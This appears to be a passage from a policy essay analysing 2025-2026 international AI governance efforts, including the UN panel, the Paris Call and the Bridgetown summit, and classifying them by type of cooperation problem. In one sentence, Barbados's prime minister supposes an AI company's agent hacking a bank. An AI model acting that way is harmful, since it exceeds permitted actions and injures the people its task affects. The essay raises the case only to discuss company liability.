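The General Assembly created the dialogue and the panel by resolution in August 2025. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the dialogue's mandate as discussing international cooperation and sharing good practice. The panel has 40 experts, and Guterres called it the world's "early warning system and evidence engine" in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. The skills network has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM (2026). The fund,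 which would require the most money from governments, still has no named donors, and nobody has created the agency. Governments created the bodies that required little of them but did not establish the expensive ones, which strongly supports the cheapness explanation.

The panel is evidence against another explanation, that arrangements form only when the frontier states want them. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. That September, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. American opposition did not stop the panel from forming or from criticising American companies. It could still make the panel less useful, because those companies hold much of the evidence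 its experts need.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. According to Berliner Zeitung, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a debate on AI before. Much of what delegates wanted was coordination. Costa Rica proposed that they make progress on shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports before the 2027 meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Later, governments might accept each other's tests and certificates.

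The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested a more ambitious result, a roadmap with a common framework for evaluating frontier models and minimum requirements for transparency. In November, Guterres was still asking governments to begin talks on a similar framework, so the July meeting evidently didn't settle one. Coordination among nearly 200 countries can be slow even when no one wants to cheat.

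### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 states and the president of the European Commission. They wanted AI companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Støre compared such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

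None of the first signatories governs a frontier state. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list, and that the signatories had not specified thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that they did not ask for a slowdown.

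This is a suasion problem in which weaker states want restraint from stronger ones, and the signatories attached no payment or penalty. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the Commission had signed by late November. The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether the institution will form, because a state with no frontier laboratory can endorse testing of frontier models without giving up much.

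Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, argued that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes him saying that the EU and the US government could act at once by enforcing existing laws and making developers liable. If he is right, some signatories could already put more pressure on companies, though this would require more of them than signing a text.

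### Macron's Paris Call and access to markets

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 politicians, company heads, researchers and campaigners, partly by video. The meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is separate from the statement countries signed at the Paris summit the year before. It begins by reaffirming a "shared interest and common responsibility" in safe and widely available AI.

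The commitments are fairly specific. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose the known risks of their systems, help qualified outsiders evaluate them and provide a way to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. All signatories would publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format.

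OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement.

Several of these promises pose a collaboration problem. A developer that discloses embarrassing risks may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each could gain by disclosing less than it promised. The theory predicts monitoring and penalties here, but the signatories agreed to neither. They may have signed because the promises, without enforcement, required so little. Anthropic had already shown that it could switch off its models by taking two offline in June to comply with an American order.

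Macron suggested a penalty two weeks later, in a message to the Bridgetown summit. He argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the call's principles, according to dpa-AFX. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants a stricter condition, with countries excluding companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

A developer has more reason to keep its safety promises if access to a market depends on keeping them, not just on signing. Suppose access is worth 3 to the developer and keeping the promises costs 2. If signing is enough for access, the developer gets 3 by signing and changing nothing, and 3 − 2 = 1 by keeping its promises. If regulators instead expel any developer they catch breaking its promises, and they catch it with probability q, the developer gets 3(1 − q) on average by breaking them. It then keeps them only if q is at least 2/3.

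A market-access rule therefore still needs good monitoring, and a developer will ignore it if the market is too small. It also requires importing countries to give up products their own firms want. No government appears to have adopted Macron's condition, so it is not yet an example of states solving the problem.

### Bridgetown and the risk management framework

The UN and Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight". The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that nobody planned to negotiate an outcome at the summit.

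The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and Gill expected Chinese experts to attend. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence afterwards that either country had committed to the framework. It described the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal with no firm promises of money.

UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* lists coordinated testing, common standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of frontier models. These proposals involve several types of cooperation problem. Agreeing on common standards and tests is mostly a coordination problem, but a government might be tempted to shield its own companies from independent oversight.

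Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted stronger rights for countries that buy AI. She said an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and her government should be able to shut off any model it had bought. These would be real concessions by AI companies, but Barbados has little to offer in return. It would need larger customers to demand the same terms.

### The cases side by side

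Some classifications in this table are uncertain, especially those of the military understanding and the limit on frontier development. The depth ratings are also judgments about what an arrangement requires, or would require if states accepted it.

| Arrangement or proposal | Problem type | Predicted form | Actual form | Depth | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institutes' shared guidance | Coordination | Convention with little policing | Written guidance, no policing | Low | US only |
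| International AI Safety Report | Coordination | Common account open to all | Expert report that binds nobody | Very low | Both in the interim edition |
| Seoul plan for risk thresholds | Coordination and collaboration | Shared definition, then checks | None by the next summit | Moderate | US only |
| Paris and New Delhi summit statements | Coordination | Common principles | Voluntary statements | Very low | China at both, US only in New Delhi |
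| Council of Europe convention | Mainly coordination | Common rules, light monitoring | Binding treaty with reports but no penalties | Moderate | US signed, China did not |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Coordination | Shared evidence and open talks | Expert panel and open talks | Very low | US voted against the panel, China for it |
| US-China incident channel | Assurance | Exchange of information | Channel announced, operation unconfirmed | Low | Both |
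| Human control of military AI | Assurance or collaboration | Reassurance, or a rule with checks | Oral understanding | Unclear | Both |
| Norwegian-Finnish call | Suasion | Payment or pressure | Appeal with neither | High for frontier states | Neither on the first list |
| Paris Call | Collaboration | Monitoring and penalties | Promises without sanctions | Low so far | Neither signed on the day |
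| Bridgetown framework | Coordination and collaboration | Common terms, and oversight with checks | Call for talks | Undecided | No known commitment |
| Controls on chipmaking machines | Suasion | Bargain run by the leader | Allied licences under US pressure | High for the allies | US leads, China is the target |
| Autonomous weapons treaty | Deadlock | None | Further talks until 2028 | High | Both in the talks, US opposes binding rules |
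| Limit on frontier development | Collaboration or deadlock | Checks and penalties, or no rule | None | Very high | Neither |

Coordination proposals produced arrangements with little policing, and the two frontier states have no binding limit on development. Both results fit the theory. But most of the arrangements that formed required little of their members, so most of these results could also have been predicted from how much each proposal would require.

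The campaign for AI "red lines" shows the same difficulty. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI and to enforce the bans. They wanted an agreement by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). With about a month left, no agreement was in sight. All three explanations predict this failure, because enforced bans create a collaboration problem, would be deep and don't appeal to the US government.

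### When governments refuse something cheap

Proposals that governments rejected despite their low burden are more informative. The United States rejected the 2025 Paris statement and voted against the UN panel, though neither would have restrained any American company. A low burden therefore can't explain why it then accepted the New Delhi declaration and the incident channel.

Britain behaved similarly. Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined Macron's meeting on 9 November, as did Japan's Sanae Takaichi and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the states that had signed, but not Britain, Japan or the United States. Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore sharing good practice on AI testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United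 Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. So Britain was willing to sign a statement about AI safety with Norway, which had backed the Paris Call.

Japan's reasons are a little clearer. Takaichi said after the meeting that states might take different approaches to overseeing models. A government that finds several approaches acceptable might still hesitate to endorse the one another government prefers. That would be a small coordination problem of the kind Krasner described. But Britain or Japan may just have needed more time. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government among the signatories, three times the number of states that had signed on the day.

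Supporters of the explanation that arrangements form when they demand little of governments can reply that signing sometimes creates a hidden burden. A government that endorses the idea of a UN verification body may later have to explain why it won't let inspectors in. This could account for American reluctance, but it also makes the explanation harder to test. If we infer a hidden burden whenever a government refuses, the explanation can fit any result. We would need evidence of the burden from before the refusal, just as we do for the type of problem.

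### When governments accept something expensive

The clearest example of a costly arrangement in the table is the control of chipmaking machines, under which Dutch and Japanese companies gave up sales. The suasion model predicts such an arrangement if the leader compensates or pressures the others, and the United States used both threats and exemptions. A theory that only shallow agreements form would not predict it. The type of problem also explains the arrangement's form, a selective bargain run by the leader.

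This case is the best evidence in the table that arrangements form because of the type of cooperation problem rather than because they demand little of states. But the controls are mainly about rivalry with China, not safety. The United States, a frontier state, also wanted them badly, and that would explain them too.

No safety agreement that requires comparable sacrifices has formed. The Council of Europe's treaty comes closest in its legal form, but a legally binding treaty may require little change in behavior, and governments chose this one's exemptions themselves. A good record of keeping such promises may show only that they were easy to keep, as Downs and colleagues argued about compliance in general.

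The Paris Call is the opposite case, a shallow arrangement for what is partly a collaboration problem. Its quick success supports the explanation that arrangements form when they demand little, because the signatories joined without waiting for monitoring. The type theory could still be right that the difficult promises won't last without monitoring, but the call is only two weeks old, so it's too early to know.

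### How much follows from what the frontier states want

The strongest form of the third explanation is false. States created the UN panel over American objections, and dozens of states endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish call although neither frontier state did. Every row of the table is consistent with a weaker version, that no arrangement binds the frontier states unless they want it to.

But this is close to saying that governments don't accept rules they don't want. The four types also start from what states want, so the weaker version partly overlaps with them. It adds something only if we can predict what the frontier states will accept, or if their wishes count for more than other states' wishes.

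We can predict much of what the United States did from its earlier statements. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Two days later he and Xi met at the White House, and their governments announced the incident channel. Both the rejection and the channel fit his stated dislike of global regulation. They also fit an assurance problem, because a call from Beijing would help Washington during a cyber incident and a UN vote would not.

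The same approach works less well for China. It wasn't among the first signatories of an appeal for a new institution built by UN members, even though its officials say that the UN should have a central role in governing AI. The institution would enable verification, which China may fear more than it likes the UN. Beijing may also have had a diplomatic reason to wait, since Xi was about to meet Trump. It's also possible that the organisers didn't ask China to sign.

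American power is clearest in what Washington can do without an agreement. In June 2026 the administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Macron called the order "strictly nationalist". Days later, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

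Such a scheme could become a deep safety arrangement, because the United States could withhold something valuable from partners that ignored its conditions. As in Krasner's broadcasting case, the strong country could go ahead alone. Its partners would also have no equivalent control over the United States.

### How much 14 cases can decide

The table's 14 rows provide much less evidence than 14 independent cases would, because the same governments appear repeatedly. Of the six states that signed the Paris Call on the day it was launched, five had already signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicted overlapping institutions of this sort and warned that governments might choose whichever suited them. When governments do this, two arrangements in the table may reflect the same decision.

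Results that both explanations predict also add little evidence. Suppose a result has an 80% chance if the type theory is right and a 70% chance if arrangements form because they demand little of states. That result favours the type theory by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14 to 1. Twelve independent results like it would together favour the theory by only about 5 to 1. A single result with chances of 80% and 20% would favour it by 4 to 1.

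Doubts about classification weaken this evidence further. Suppose there is a 30% chance that we put the case under the wrong type, and that the right type would reverse the theory's prediction. The theory's 80% then falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and the ratio falls from 4 to 3.1. If we are just as likely to have misjudged the depth, the other explanation's 20% rises to 38%, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. The controls on chipmaking machines are roughly this kind of case.

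Most of these arrangements are also too new for us to know whether they will last. We may never be able to test this well for the understanding on military AI, because without monitoring we won't know whether either army has kept it.

The Bridgetown framework allows a better test, since we can make the predictions before governments negotiate. To separate the effect of problem type from that of cost, we should look for a shared standard that is expensive to adopt and a promise that is cheap but easy to break in secret. Compatible incident reporting could provide both. Gill noted that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, so many poor countries would have to spend heavily to use a common system. Rich countries could join at little expense and omit incidents that embarrassed their companies. If poor countries built the teams while rich ones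 resisted checks on their reports, problem type would explain more than cost. If rich countries accepted the checks and poor ones stayed out because of the expense, cost would explain more.
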